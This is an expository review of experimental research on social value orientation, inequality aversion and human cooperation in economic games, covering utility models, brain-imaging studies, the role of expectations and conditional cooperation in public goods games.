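Two of these choices test the fixed weight directly. In each, the chooser can give up 100 to bring the other person 400 more, by moving from (700, 200) to (600, 600) or from (600, 300) to (500, 700). In the two-weight model, people make either sacrifice only if their w is above 0.25, so the same share should make each one. But 73% made the sacrifice that led to equal payoffs, and only 33% made the one that left them behind. The groups were small and came from different cities, but a gap of 40 points is too large to put down to chance.

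The choices involving 400 each are harder to explain with Fehr and Schmidt's model. About half of the people gave up 25 so that someone level with them would get 350 more, which put them well behind. No inequality-averse person would do that. But when the other person's extra 350 cost them nothing, 31% still refused it, so a substantial minority did mind being behind.

Charness and Rabin also fitted several models to 903 choices. The two-weight model, which puts a single weight w on the other's payoff, fitted better than pure self-interest, with w estimated at 0.27. Letting w depend on whether the chooser was ahead or behind improved the fit further, by more than twice as much. The estimated w was then 0.73 (36 degrees) when the chooser was ahead and practically zero when the chooser was behind. So the average chooser looked prosocial towards people who had less and individualist towards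 people who had more.

These estimates assume that everyone has the same preferences and makes occasional mistakes. An average near zero can hide the fact that some people would help a richer person while others would reduce that person's payoff. Charness and Rabin estimate that when the chooser's own money is not at stake, about 70% of choices reflect social-welfare preferences, 20% inequality aversion and 10% competitiveness.

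Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, ran a sharper test of how people choose when giving leaves them with less than the other person. They gave each person in 30 pairs $10 and let one member of each pair send any whole number of dollars to the other, who received three times that amount. Sending even one dollar left the sender with $9 and the other person with $13. Inequality aversion therefore predicts that nobody sends anything, but 19 of the 30 sent money. Neither the other participants nor the experimenters could tell who had sent what, so the senders were not protecting their reputations.

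People are even more generous when giving costs them nothing. Kuss, Falk and colleagues (2015), in *Neuronal correlates of social decision making are influenced by social value orientation*, gave 20 prosocials and 20 proselfs a series of choices in which their own payment stayed the same and only the other person's varied. For example, they might receive €6 themselves and choose whether the other person got €10 or €4. Someone who wanted the smallest difference would choose €4. Prosocials chose the larger amount 90% of the time and proselfs 92%, even though it would widen the gap in about half of the possible combinations. This is stronger evidence against a general dislike of gaps than against Eek and Gärling's view, because choosing the larger amount meant giving up exact equality in only about a fifth of the combinations.

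The best evidence for a negative weight comes from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt report that people reject offers below 20% of the sum about half the time. Positive weights cannot explain these rejections, because they make any split better than nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, an offer of 20% leaves the responder behind by 60% of the sum, so a responder with α above 1/3 prefers that both get nothing.

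Charness and Rabin attribute these rejections to anger at the person who made the offer. In their experiment, 36 people chose between (200, 800) and (0, 0) when the other person had done nothing to create the situation, and none of them destroyed the money. But in two versions where the other person had passed up an equal split, only 9% and 12% chose (0, 0). People punished too rarely in all these versions for the experiment to settle whether anger explains the rejections.

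The weight people give to the gains of someone who has more than they do may also depend on their relationship with that person. In *Besluitvorming in sociale context* ("Decision-making in a social context"), Schödler, Declerck and Boone had people work in pairs, as leader and subordinate or as equal teammates, and then evaluate divisions of money. Leaders minded being behind more than teammates did, and subordinates minded it less. Prosocials were more averse to inequality than other people, especially when they were ahead.

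Social-welfare preferences can also fail to predict choices in larger groups. Charness and Rabin's model for groups assumes that people want to raise both the total and the lowest payoff. Cox and Sadiraj tested these assumptions separately in groups of four, where one person chose among three divisions and always received the same amount. When only the total and the distribution of the others' payoffs varied, 5 of 33 choosers picked the highest total. When the total was fixed and the lowest payoff varied, 2 of 32 picked the division that was best for the worst-off person. Selfish people would have had no preference among the divisions, so a third of them should have picked the predicted option by chance. A model that fits choices in pairs may therefore fail in larger groups, where many social dilemmas take place.

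### Curved indifference lines

About half of the people in Cox and Sadiraj's $10 experiment sent between $1 and $9. A kink at the diagonal cannot explain this, because all the possible divisions were on or above the diagonal. A person with straight indifference lines in that region would send everything if their w was above 1/3 and nothing if it was below.

Curved lines allow amounts in between. Suppose a person's utility is

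U = √x + w√y.

The other person's dollar is then worth w√(x/y) of one's own, which equals w only when both have the same amount. If the other person has four times as much, their dollar is worth w/2. In the $10 experiment, a person would send $2 if w = 0.5, $5 if w = 0.7 and $7 if w = 1.

Curves are therefore a rival explanation for choices between the ends of the Slider's lines. On question 5, which runs from (100, 50) to (50, 100), an inequality-averse person either stays at (100, 50) or stops at exactly (75, 75). A person who follows the square-root formula with w = 0.85 stops at about (87, 63), without caring about equality itself. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that in their model, someone dividing a fixed sum gives either nothing or half, unless β is exactly 0.5. They note that a non-linear version would avoid this limitation but be harder to work with.

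A curve can also make people look less generous when they are behind, because each extra dollar for the other person counts for less as that person gets richer. But the square-root curve bends too little to account for Charness and Rabin's results. Under it, the w needed to choose (600, 600) over (700, 200) falls to 0.19, and the w needed to choose (500, 700) over (600, 300) falls to 0.23. For 73% to make the first sacrifice and 33% the second, about 40% of people would need a w in that narrow range. And no curve with a positive weight on the other's payoff can explain the 31% who refused to let the other person have an extra 350 at no cost to themselves.

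Cox and Sadiraj combine the two ideas in a model they call egocentric altruism. Its indifference lines are curved, the weight on the other's payoff may depend on whether the person is ahead or behind, and people always prefer the larger share of an unequal division for themselves. The model accounts for the intermediate gifts, but it needs three numbers instead of one to describe a person's preferences over the two payoffs.

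Modellers may also need different formulas for different people. Fehr and Schmidt describe a study by James Andreoni and John Miller, who had people divide tokens that were worth different amounts to the two recipients. Nearly half kept almost everything, about 30% equalised the money and about 20% seemed to maximise a weighted total. The two-weight model describes the first and third groups, but not the equalisers. According to Cox and Sadiraj, 98% of the participants made choices consistent with maximising some utility function, so the equalisers were no less rational than the rest.

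### What brain scans can add

In *Activity in the amygdala elicited by unfair divisions predicts social value orientation*, Haruno and Frith (2009) scanned 25 prosocials and 14 individualists while they rated divisions of money between themselves and another person. They used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Brain activity differed between the groups only in the amygdala, a deep brain structure associated with emotional responses. In prosocials, amygdala activity rose with inequality and predicted how strongly each person disliked unequal divisions. This dislike did not weaken when people did another mental task at the same time. Haruno and Frith concluded that automatic emotional processing is at the core of a prosocial orientation.

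The brain scans support the idea that many prosocials respond to inequality itself. But in an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Frith equated a prosocial orientation with a dislike of unfairness, which leaves out prosocials who want the largest joint gain. To find out whether the brains of this second group respond differently, researchers would first have to sort prosocials by motive, for example with the nine extra Slider questions.

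Later studies have had mixed results. Fermin, Sakagami and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of economic preferences in the structure and function of the amygdala*, compared 15 prosocials with 18 proselfs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Prosocials had a larger left amygdala and more amygdala activity, while proselfs had more tissue and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex associated with deliberation. But the groups were small, and the researchers had sorted people partly by their choices in another prisoner's dilemma, so some of the link with cooperation came from the sorting itself. Kuss and colleagues expected prosocials to show stronger responses in the amygdala and reward areas during generous choices, but found no such difference. Proselfs instead showed more activity in the middle of the prefrontal cortex when they chose generously at no cost to themselves.

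None of these comparisons can show that the amygdala causes anyone to prefer equality. The amygdala responds to many things, so activity there is weak evidence of any particular emotion. A larger amygdala might make people more prosocial, or years of cooperating might enlarge it. Fermin and colleagues consider both genes and experience as possible causes. Gospic, Mohlin and colleagues (2011), in *Limbic Justice*, note that earlier imaging studies could not easily identify which regions play a causal role in such decisions.

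The signal may not even represent inequality. In 2014 Haruno, Kimura and Frith found that unequal offers in the ultimatum game were linked to activity in prosocials' amygdala and nucleus accumbens, a reward area. They then scanned other people in a version where rejecting an offer no longer punished the person who had made it. The offers were still unequal, but the activity linked to inequality disappeared.

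## Beliefs about what others will do

Many people would choose one move against a cooperator and another against a defector, but they have to choose without knowing the other player's move. They act on an expectation, a belief about how likely the other player is to cooperate. Predictions of behaviour in a social dilemma therefore have to take into account this belief as well as the person's orientation.

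### How likely cooperation has to be

Let p be the player's estimate of the probability that the other will cooperate. The player compares the average transformed payoff from each move, giving weight p to the payoff if the other cooperates and 1 − p to the payoff if the other defects.

Take a player with w = 0.5 and given payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0. In transformed payoffs, this player gains 1 by cooperating with a cooperator (6 instead of 5) and loses 0.5 by cooperating with a defector (2.5 instead of 3). Cooperating is better on average when

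p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.5,

that is, when p is above 1/3.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same player loses 0.5 by cooperating with a cooperator (4.5 instead of 5) and gains 1 by cooperating with a defector (2.5 instead of 1.5). Cooperating is then better when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 0.5,

that is, when p is below 2/3. A player who thinks cooperation 80% likely should therefore cooperate in one game and defect in the other.

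For any w, cooperating is better when w exceeds the player's expected cost divided by the other's expected gain:

w > [p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)] / [p(R − S) + (1 − p)(T − P)].

| Expected probability of cooperation | w needed with payoffs 5, 4, 2, 0 | w needed with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

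Expecting the other player to cooperate favours cooperation when defecting gains more against a defector (P − S) than against a cooperator (T − R), and discourages it when defecting gains less. If the two gains are equal, p drops out of the formula. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for example, both gains are 1, and a player needs a w above 0.5 to cooperate, whatever they expect.

Murphy and Ackermann (2015), in *Social preferences, positive expectations, and trust based cooperation*, criticise using payoffs alone to rate how strongly a prisoner's dilemma discourages cooperation. The usual rating, the index of cooperation, is (R − P)/(T − S). It is 0.4 for both games in the table, yet the same change in expectations makes a player more willing to cooperate in one and less willing in the other. Murphy and Ackermann show that cooperating out of trust can maximise expected utility when a model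 includes both the player's social preferences and their expectations. The index alone determines the w needed to cooperate only if the player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If k is the index, that player needs a w above (1 − k)/(1 + k), which is 0.43 in both games.

### Goals and expectations

Psychologists had already combined motives with expectations, though without this formula. Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel reviewed two decades of laboratory games in *Twenty Years of Experimental Gaming* (1977) and proposed goal/expectation theory. The theory holds that people cooperate when their goal is mutual cooperation and they expect the other player to cooperate. If they have this goal but don't expect cooperation, they defect for fear of being exploited. A player who expects cooperation but doesn't have the goal can exploit the other.

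A goal of mutual cooperation is not the same as a positive weight on the other's gain. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, a player with w = 0.5 behaves as Pruitt and Kimmel's theory predicts. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same player cooperates only if the other player is not too likely to cooperate. A player with w above 2/3 cooperates in either game, whatever they expect the other player to do.

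Later researchers drew two claims from the theory. The first is that expectations moderate the effect of orientation, meaning that how much orientation matters depends on what people expect others to do. In the strict form of this claim, prosocials cooperate if they expect cooperation, and proselfs defect whatever they expect. The second is that expectations mediate the effect, meaning that orientation affects cooperation partly through what people expect. Prosocials expect more cooperation, and this makes them cooperate more. Both claims can be true, and Bogaert, Boone and Declerck combined them in a 2008 review.

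The two-weight model also implies a kind of moderation, but a milder one than the strict claim. Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the advantage of cooperating by

(1 + w) × [(P − S) − (T − R)].

The change has the same sign for everyone with w above −1, and is larger for people who care more about the other player. A purely self-interested player with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 loses 2 by cooperating with a defector but only 1 by cooperating with a cooperator. They should defect either way, but if people sometimes make mistakes, and make them less often when they would lose more, even this player would cooperate more when expecting cooperation. The model does not include mediation, because its formula does not link w and p.

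### Why prosocials expect more cooperation

How people weigh their own and others' gains is linked to what they expect others to do. Pletzer and colleagues combined 33 studies with 4,793 participants and found that prosocials expected 0.405 standard deviations more cooperation than proselfs did. If expectations follow bell curves, a randomly chosen prosocial would expect more cooperation than a randomly chosen proself about 61% of the time. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished reduced the difference to 0.30, although the 12 unpublished studies in the sample showed as large a difference as the published ones.

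Prosocials expected more cooperation from others than individualists did, by 0.402 standard deviations, and more than competitors did, by 0.481. Individualists and competitors did not differ clearly, but the 13 studies that compared them included only about 130 competitors, more than half of them in two studies. The data are compatible with a difference of a third of a standard deviation in either direction.

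Researchers have proposed three accounts of how orientation and expectations become linked:

- **The triangle hypothesis**, from Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski (1970), attributes expectations to experience. Competitive people provoke competition, even from people who would otherwise cooperate, and conclude that everyone is competitive. Cooperative people meet both kinds and learn that others vary. On a chart of people's own orientation against the orientations they expect, the answers spread out towards the cooperative end and form a triangle.
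- **Assumed similarity** means that people of every orientation project their own preferences onto others. Prosocials expect prosocials, and competitors expect competitors.
- **The cone model** also involves projection, but the effect is strongest among individualists. A possible reason is that most people overestimate how selfish others are, so individualists find their own motive and the popular stereotype in agreement.

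Projection can be reasonable. Suppose a player knows nothing about the others and considers every possible share of cooperators equally likely. The player's own inclination is then a sample of one. By Bayes' rule, a player inclined to cooperate should estimate the share of cooperators at 2/3, and a player inclined to defect should estimate it at 1/3.

Ackermann and Murphy asked people to complete the Slider Measure a second time by guessing which option most earlier participants had chosen, and paid them for accurate guesses. Scores from these guesses correlated at 0.63 with people's own Slider scores, a strong sign of projection. Just under half of the participants were prosocial, but only 31% expected most others to be. This gap fits the stereotype of selfishness, but it does not show that people were too pessimistic, because they were guessing the most common choice, which can differ from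 the average one.

The data that Pletzer and colleagues collected cannot show which account is right, because all three predict that prosocials expect more cooperation. The accounts differ about which orientations people expect in others, but individualists and competitors would both defect, so expecting defection could mean expecting either one. Decomposed games distinguish the two, and when Kuhlman and Wimberley (1976) asked about expectations in those games, individualists and competitors gave different answers. Aksoy and Weesie (2012) found that expectations varied less among individualists than among prosocials or competitors, which Pletzer and colleagues regard as convincing evidence for the cone model.

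### Do expectations cause cooperation?

Three average correlations underlie the claim that expectations carry part of the effect of orientation:

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Orientation and expectations | 0.207 |
| Expectations and cooperation | 0.626 |
| Orientation and cooperation | 0.317 |

The last figure is close to the 0.30 that *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009) reported from 82 studies. To divide the last figure into a direct effect and an effect through expectations, Pletzer and colleagues estimated how strongly expectations predict cooperation among people with the same orientation. That link is about 0.585, and multiplying it by 0.207 gives 0.121 for the effect through expectations. The remaining 0.196 is the direct effect. On this reading, expectations account for nearly two fifths of the total effect.

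The same correlations also fit a model in which orientation does not affect cooperation through expectations. In this model, orientation directly affects only whether people cooperate, and people then expect others to choose as they did. The correlation between orientation and expectations should then be 0.317 × 0.626 = 0.198, close to the observed 0.207. Pletzer and colleagues acknowledge that correlations cannot establish the causal order, and rely on other evidence for it.

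*Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) combined 212 results on trust and cooperation. If people adjusted their expectations of others to justify their own choices, trust and cooperation should be more strongly correlated when researchers ask about expectations after the choice. The correlation was 0.58 in studies that asked before the choice and 0.55 in studies that asked after it. This is good evidence against this kind of justification, but someone who has already decided to cooperate can project that intention onto others before making the choice.

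Balliet and Van Lange also found that a general disposition to trust people correlated with cooperation at 0.26, compared with 0.58 for expectations about the particular game. Expectations about the game should predict cooperation better because they are more specific. People also have more opportunity to project their own intentions onto others when forming them, which could account for some of the difference.

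Another of their findings is hard to reconcile with the two-weight model. Expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.65 in games with an index of 0.33, and at 0.45 in games with an index of 0.50, where the players' interests conflict less. The model does not explain why the index itself would affect the correlation this way. Under the model, expectations should make no difference in Balliet and Van Lange's own example of a prisoner's dilemma, which has payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and an index of 0.33.

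### Players who can see what they are facing

Experimenters can get round the problem of causal order by controlling the other player's moves. In 1975 Kuhlman and Marshello had people of known orientation play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against fixed strategies. Pletzer and colleagues summarise the results, which come to this:

| | Against constant cooperation | Against a copy of their own last move | Against constant defection |
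|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosocials** | Cooperated | Cooperated | Stopped cooperating |
| **Individualists** | Defected | Cooperated | Defected |
| **Competitors** | Defected | Defected | Defected |

The individualists acted in their own interest, defecting against a constant cooperator and cooperating with an opponent who copied their previous move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, someone who defects against a constant cooperator earns 5 in every round. Against a copier, constant defection earns 5 once and then 1 in each later round, while constant cooperation earns 3 in every round. Competitors gave up that higher income by defecting against the copier too, because cooperating could at best have earned them as much as their opponent.

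The prosocials' reaction to constant defection is harder to interpret. A player with w = 0.5 would also stop cooperating with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, but not with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prosocials may also have stopped because they resented how the other player treated them. Fixed strategies change both what a player expects and how they feel about the other player, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

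Kuhlman and Marshello's results suggest that proselfs do not cooperate just because they expect cooperation, and Boone and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2010. But in ten studies that reported the groups separately, Pletzer and colleagues found that expectations correlated with cooperation among proselfs (0.581) as well as prosocials (0.684). The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.069), although with so few studies a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

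Among proselfs, the link between expecting others to cooperate and cooperating was weaker in repeated games (0.439) than in games played once (0.650). It should be stronger in repeated games if proselfs cooperate with people they trust in order to keep a profitable relationship going. Each figure rests on five studies, but neither supports the strict claim that expectations matter only to prosocials.

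Part of the explanation may be that many proselfs are not purely self-interested. Someone with w = 0.35 who fits the two-weight model counts as an individualist on the Slider Measure. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, this person should cooperate if they think the other person is at least 70% likely to do so. Prosocials with higher weights can be less confident and still cooperate, and according to Pletzer and colleagues they also expect more cooperation to begin with.

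### Expectations in public goods games

Ackermann and Murphy measured orientation and expectations in the same people and used both to predict contributions to a public good. Their 128 participants completed the Slider Measure, played a public goods game once in groups of four, and then guessed the average contribution of the other three. After some further tasks, they played ten more rounds in fixed groups.

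In the single round, expectations alone explained about 56% of the variance in contributions (r = 0.75), and Slider scores alone about 10% (r = 0.32). Together with people's guesses about others' orientations, they explained 60%. In the ten-round game, the same three measures explained between 51% and 78%, depending on the round. Adding Slider scores to expectations improved the prediction in eight of the ten rounds, but usually only slightly. Preferences and beliefs together therefore explain more than half of the variance, with beliefs accounting for most of that.

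Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, tested whether a game's name changes the balance between orientation and beliefs. In Zurich, 188 people played a public goods game with the same payoffs under one of four names: the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or the Game. In a single round, the name made no clear difference to contributions, which averaged between 10.5 and 11.9 of the 20 tokens. Scores on the slider measure of social value orientation correlated with contributions at 0.64 in the Community Game and 0.21 in the Wall Street Game. Most of this difference disappears among people with the same expectations of others, which suggests that orientation affected contributions largely through beliefs.

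When people played ten rounds with changing partners, contributions and expectations were similar across the two games in the first round, but contributions then diverged. Average contributions were 11.2 tokens in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. Prosocials in the Community Game gave 76% of their tokens at the start and 67% at the end, while those in the Wall Street Game began at about half and finished below a third.

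Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community name encouraged prosocials to act on the preferences they already had. But they ran only two sessions under each name, and people in the same session kept meeting and influencing one another. A few unusually generous players in the Community sessions could have produced much of the gap, especially if others gave more in response.

### Conditional cooperation

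In a linear public goods game, the two-weight model predicts that people will contribute everything or nothing, regardless of what they expect others to do. If expectations still predict contributions this well, either people are projecting their own choices onto others or the model misdescribes their preferences.

Ackermann and Murphy's participants also filled in a table showing how much they would give if the others gave 0 on average, 1 on average, and so on up to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then gave whatever their table specified, so the answers could cost real money. Because the table stated the others' average, participants did not have to guess it, and projection could not affect their answers.

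Of the 128 participants, 78% were conditional cooperators, meaning that they gave more when others gave more:

| Pattern in the table | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Matched the others exactly or almost exactly | 24% |
| Mostly gave less than the others | 27% |
| Mostly gave more than the others | 11% |
| Sometimes gave more, sometimes less | 16% |
| Gave nothing at any level | 14% |
| Gave more up to a point, then less | 5% |
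| Anything else | 2% |

The two-weight model can account for the 18 people who never gave anything and for one who gave all 20 tokens at every level, together about 15% of the participants.

This group was unusually cooperative, but the pattern is widespread. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, compared earlier studies and found that conditional cooperators made up an average of 59% of people in 20 samples from Western, industrialised countries and 51% in five samples from elsewhere.

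Conditional cooperation also makes expectations partly self-fulfilling. If prosocial people expect little from each other, they give little, see their expectations confirmed and keep giving little, although all of them would have preferred to give more. Optimism can also fade, as Ackermann and Murphy show with a group of one free rider and three people who start by giving everything and then match the group's average from the previous round. By the tenth round, the group's average contribution has fallen to 1.12 tokens.

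In participants' actual groups, the lowest willingness to match among the four members correlated at 0.67 with how much the group gave after the first round. A measure of individual orientation gives little information about such effects, because the same person may be generous in one group and give nothing in another.

### Repairing the model

A dislike of inequality could explain conditional cooperation. A person who gives less than the others ends up ahead of them by the difference. Suppose the others all give the same amount, and the person's dislike of being ahead, β in Fehr and Schmidt's model, applies to the average gap. Each extra token they give then costs them 0.6 and reduces the gap by 1, so they match the others if β is above 0.6 and give nothing if it is below. They never give more than the others, because that would cost money and put them behind.

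But Charness and Rabin's estimate for people who are ahead corresponds to a β of about 0.42, well below 0.6, so the typical person would not match at all. If the dislike applies to the sum of the gaps with each person rather than their mean, a β of 0.2 is enough. Either way, when the others all give the same amount, the model predicts that a person will either match them exactly or give nothing. This fits the people who matched and the free riders, but not the many who gave somewhat more or less than the others. The model also makes cooperation fragile. In the version with average gaps, one known free rider among the other three is enough to make an inequality-averse person give nothing, since every token they give puts them further behind that free rider.

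Curved utility does better on this point. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their own payoff plus w times the sum of the square roots of the other three payoffs. The more the others give, the richer the person is compared with them, and the more a token is worth to the others relative to its cost. If the others all give the same amount, the person's best contributions are:

| w | Others give 0 | Others give 5 | Others give 10 | Others give 15 | Others give 20 |
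|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 14.8 | 20 | 20 |

With a single fixed weight for each person, this formula can account for people who match, fall short or give extra. But it also predicts that the weight determines which of these a person does, and that anyone with w below about 0.37 gives nothing. Ackermann and Murphy found only a weak connection between Slider scores and behaviour. Among the 36 people with the lowest scores, 27 were conditional cooperators of some kind and only seven were free riders, while four of the 39 people with the highest scores were free riders. Slider scores measure w only roughly, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so much overlap.

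Other economists let the weight depend on the other person. In David Levine's model, people care more about others who they believe care about them. Ackermann and Murphy could test this because they had asked people to guess others' orientations. These guesses were almost unrelated to contributions in the single round (a correlation of 0.09). Among people with the same Slider score and the same expectations about contributions, those who believed others to be more prosocial gave slightly less, which is the opposite of what Levine's model predicts. Ackermann and Murphy speculate that such people leave the giving to others.

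There is better evidence that people respond to what others actually do. Ackermann and Murphy gave the Slider Measure again after the ten rounds, and people's scores tended to rise if the rest of their group had given a lot in the last round and fall if it had given little (a correlation of 0.38). This supports reciprocity, in which good or bad treatment changes the weight people put on others' gains. But in the single round people had not learned what anyone else had given, so reciprocity can explain their choices only if they respond to treatment they expect.

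People might also contribute by mistake. Ackermann and Murphy note that simple models of selfish players who learn from their payoffs and sometimes err can reproduce the usual decline in contributions over time. They doubt that mistakes explain cooperation in general, because people also give money away in simpler tasks. Their participants also had to correctly answer questions about the rules before playing, which makes outright confusion less likely.

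Weber and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the weight with the whole table of responses. In their model, a person contributes the amount their table gives for what they expect the others to contribute. They used the model to compare countries and found that people in Britain and the United States gave more than people in Morocco and Turkey, mostly because they expected more from others. The tables were similar across these countries.

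The tables do not fully describe people's behaviour either. In Ackermann and Murphy's experiment, the amount listed in a person's table for the contribution they expected from others had a correlation of 0.67 with what they actually gave, and both expectations and Slider scores improved the prediction further. A table also applies only to the game it was filled in for, so changing the group's size or the return on each token requires a new one. A weight, if it were stable, would yield predictions for any game.

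## How well orientation predicts cooperation

*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, by Balliet, Parks and Joireman, combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between orientation and cooperation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common, which is 9%. The rest of the variation in cooperation has other sources, including people's expectations, the details of the game and chance.

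A correlation of 0.30 is easier to picture as a difference in cooperation rates. Suppose that half the players are prosocial and half proself, and that half of all players cooperate. Then 65% of the prosocials cooperate and 35% of the proselfs. Someone who predicted cooperation from every prosocial and defection from every proself would be right 65% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The same conversion works for the subgroups of studies that Balliet, Parks and Joireman compared:

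| Studies | Correlation | Shared variance | Prosocials who cooperate | Proselfs who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 9% | 65% | 35% |
| Participants not paid | 0.39 | 15% | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Participants paid | 0.23 | 5% | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Give-some games | 0.29 | 8% | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Take-some games | 0.22 | 5% | 61% | 39% |

Individual studies can find correlations far from the average. When Murphy and colleagues introduced the Slider Measure in 2011, they reported a correlation of 0.239 between people's scores and a single choice in a prisoner's dilemma. With 100 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.42, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no link to a fairly strong one.

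The correlation of 0.30 between orientation and cooperation is higher than the typical correlation in social and personality psychology, which Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet put at around 0.20 in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (2020). They also report that people's behaviour in one economic game correlates at about 0.40 with their behaviour in a different one, and at 0.70 to 0.80 with their behaviour when they play the same game again. So a researcher who wants to predict who will cooperate in a public goods game would learn only a little more from watching people play a different game than from measuring their orientation.

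In a give-some game, such as the public goods game, players decide how much of their own money to contribute. In a take-some game, they decide how much to take from a shared pool, and cooperating means taking less. When the two games have identical payoffs, the two-weight model makes the same predictions for both, but players treat them differently. In *An exploration of the motivational basis of take-some and give-some games* (Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2019), 178 Belgian students played eight versions of each. They left 68% of what they could have taken but gave 52% of what they could have given.

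The link may be stronger in give-some games because people see giving as kind and taking as exploitative, so giving brings out prosocial motives and taking brings out selfish ones. Haesevoets and colleagues tested this with questionnaires about motives and found little difference between the two group games. In a second experiment, prosocial motives did predict giving money to one other person better than they predicted taking it from them. This supports the explanation for pairs but leaves the gap in group games unexplained.

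Balliet, Parks and Joireman had also expected orientation to matter more in games played once than in repeated games, because proselfs have no selfish reason to cooperate in a single round, but they found no such difference. But repetition may also make cooperation easier to predict, because a player's average over many rounds is less noisy than a single choice.

### Situations that bring orientation out

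A trait can affect behaviour only in situations that let people express it. Someone working alone on a project can show how conscientious they are, but not how agreeable. Psychologists call these opportunities affordances, and Thielmann and colleagues used the idea to predict which traits would matter in which games. Across 770 studies of 51 personality traits and six economic games, they found that orientation had the highest average correlation with prosocial behaviour, at 0.26, based on 248 samples and almost 43,000 people. Guilt-proneness came next (0.22), followed by honesty-humility (0.20), a questionnaire trait that includes treating others fairly even when one could safely exploit them. Self-control (0.03) and extraversion (0.00) had little or no correlation with prosocial behaviour.

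On their account, orientation should matter when a person can exploit someone else, that is, gain at the other's expense, and most of all when the other cannot retaliate. The correlations for each game mostly fit:

| Game and role | The person's decision | Correlation with orientation | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | How much to return | 0.40 | 6 |
| Dictator game | How much to give | 0.32 | 37 |
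| Social dilemmas | Whether, or how much, to cooperate | 0.28 | 182 |
| Trust game, first player | How much to send | 0.27 | 15 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | How much to offer | 0.24 | 24 |
| Ultimatum game, responder | Whether to accept | −0.03 | 25 |

In the trust game, the first player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. The second player moves last and can keep everything, so any generosity can only come from concern for the other person or for doing what is right. In the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer may make a decent offer just to avoid rejection, and so look prosocial.

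The result for responders is the most informative because the two-weight model predicts it. If a proposer offers 20 out of 100, accepting is worth 20 + 80w to the responder and rejecting is worth 0, so anyone with w above −0.25 should accept. Prosocials and individualists should therefore make the same choice, and only competitors, who are rare, should refuse. The model thus predicts a correlation close to zero, which matches the result. But prosocials who dislike inequality also have a reason to reject low offers, so the correlation may hide a mix of prosocials who accept them and prosocials who reject them.

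Thielmann and colleagues' more specific predictions were less accurate. They expected clearly weaker correlations in games where the other player can respond, but the correlation was about as strong for first players in the trust game (0.27) as for players of social dilemmas (0.28). Results also varied widely between studies of the same trait. For orientation, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.53.

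Some of that variation comes from the payoffs. In prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, orientation predicted cooperation better when the index of cooperation was lower, meaning that the conflict of interests was sharper. For orientation and similar traits taken together, raising the index from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered the expected correlation by about 0.08. The two-weight model implies a peak rather than a steady trend. Orientation should predict best when the w needed to cooperate falls between the weights of the people being compared, and badly when the temptation to defect is so strong that nearly everyone should defect or so weak that nearly everyone should cooperate.

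### What sets competitors apart

Merging individualists and competitors into one proself group makes little difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where both want to defect. According to Liu and colleagues in *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?*, the merger matters only when the option that gives a person the largest advantage over the other differs from the option that gives that person the highest payoff.

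Liu and colleagues tested this outside money games with a task that measures social mindfulness, or attention to what one's choices leave for others. Participants imagined choosing an object before someone else did, for instance from three blue baseball caps and one orange one. Anyone who takes the orange cap leaves the other person with no choice of colour. Someone who takes a blue one gives up nothing unless they prefer orange. An individualist has no reason to care what is left, so should pick whichever colour they like. A competitor has a reason to take the orange cap even without liking it.

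As the model would predict, prosocials left the other person a choice most often, individualists less often and competitors least often. The order was the same whether Liu and colleagues classified people by the Triple-Dominance Measure or by the Slider.

Competitors also trusted others least. When asked how many people out of 100 would return a lost wallet with $200 in it, competitors gave lower numbers than individualists, who gave lower numbers than prosocials. When asked about people in their own community, individualists and competitors differed only under the Triple-Dominance classification. The Slider classified only 213 people as competitors, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The two-weight formula doesn't explain why competitors would be less trusting, but projection would.

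Earlier experiments that Liu and colleagues review support the same conclusion. When they can choose their partners, competitors avoid those who copy their previous move, whereas prosocials and individualists prefer them. In negotiations, competitors open with higher demands than the other two groups and then make larger concessions.

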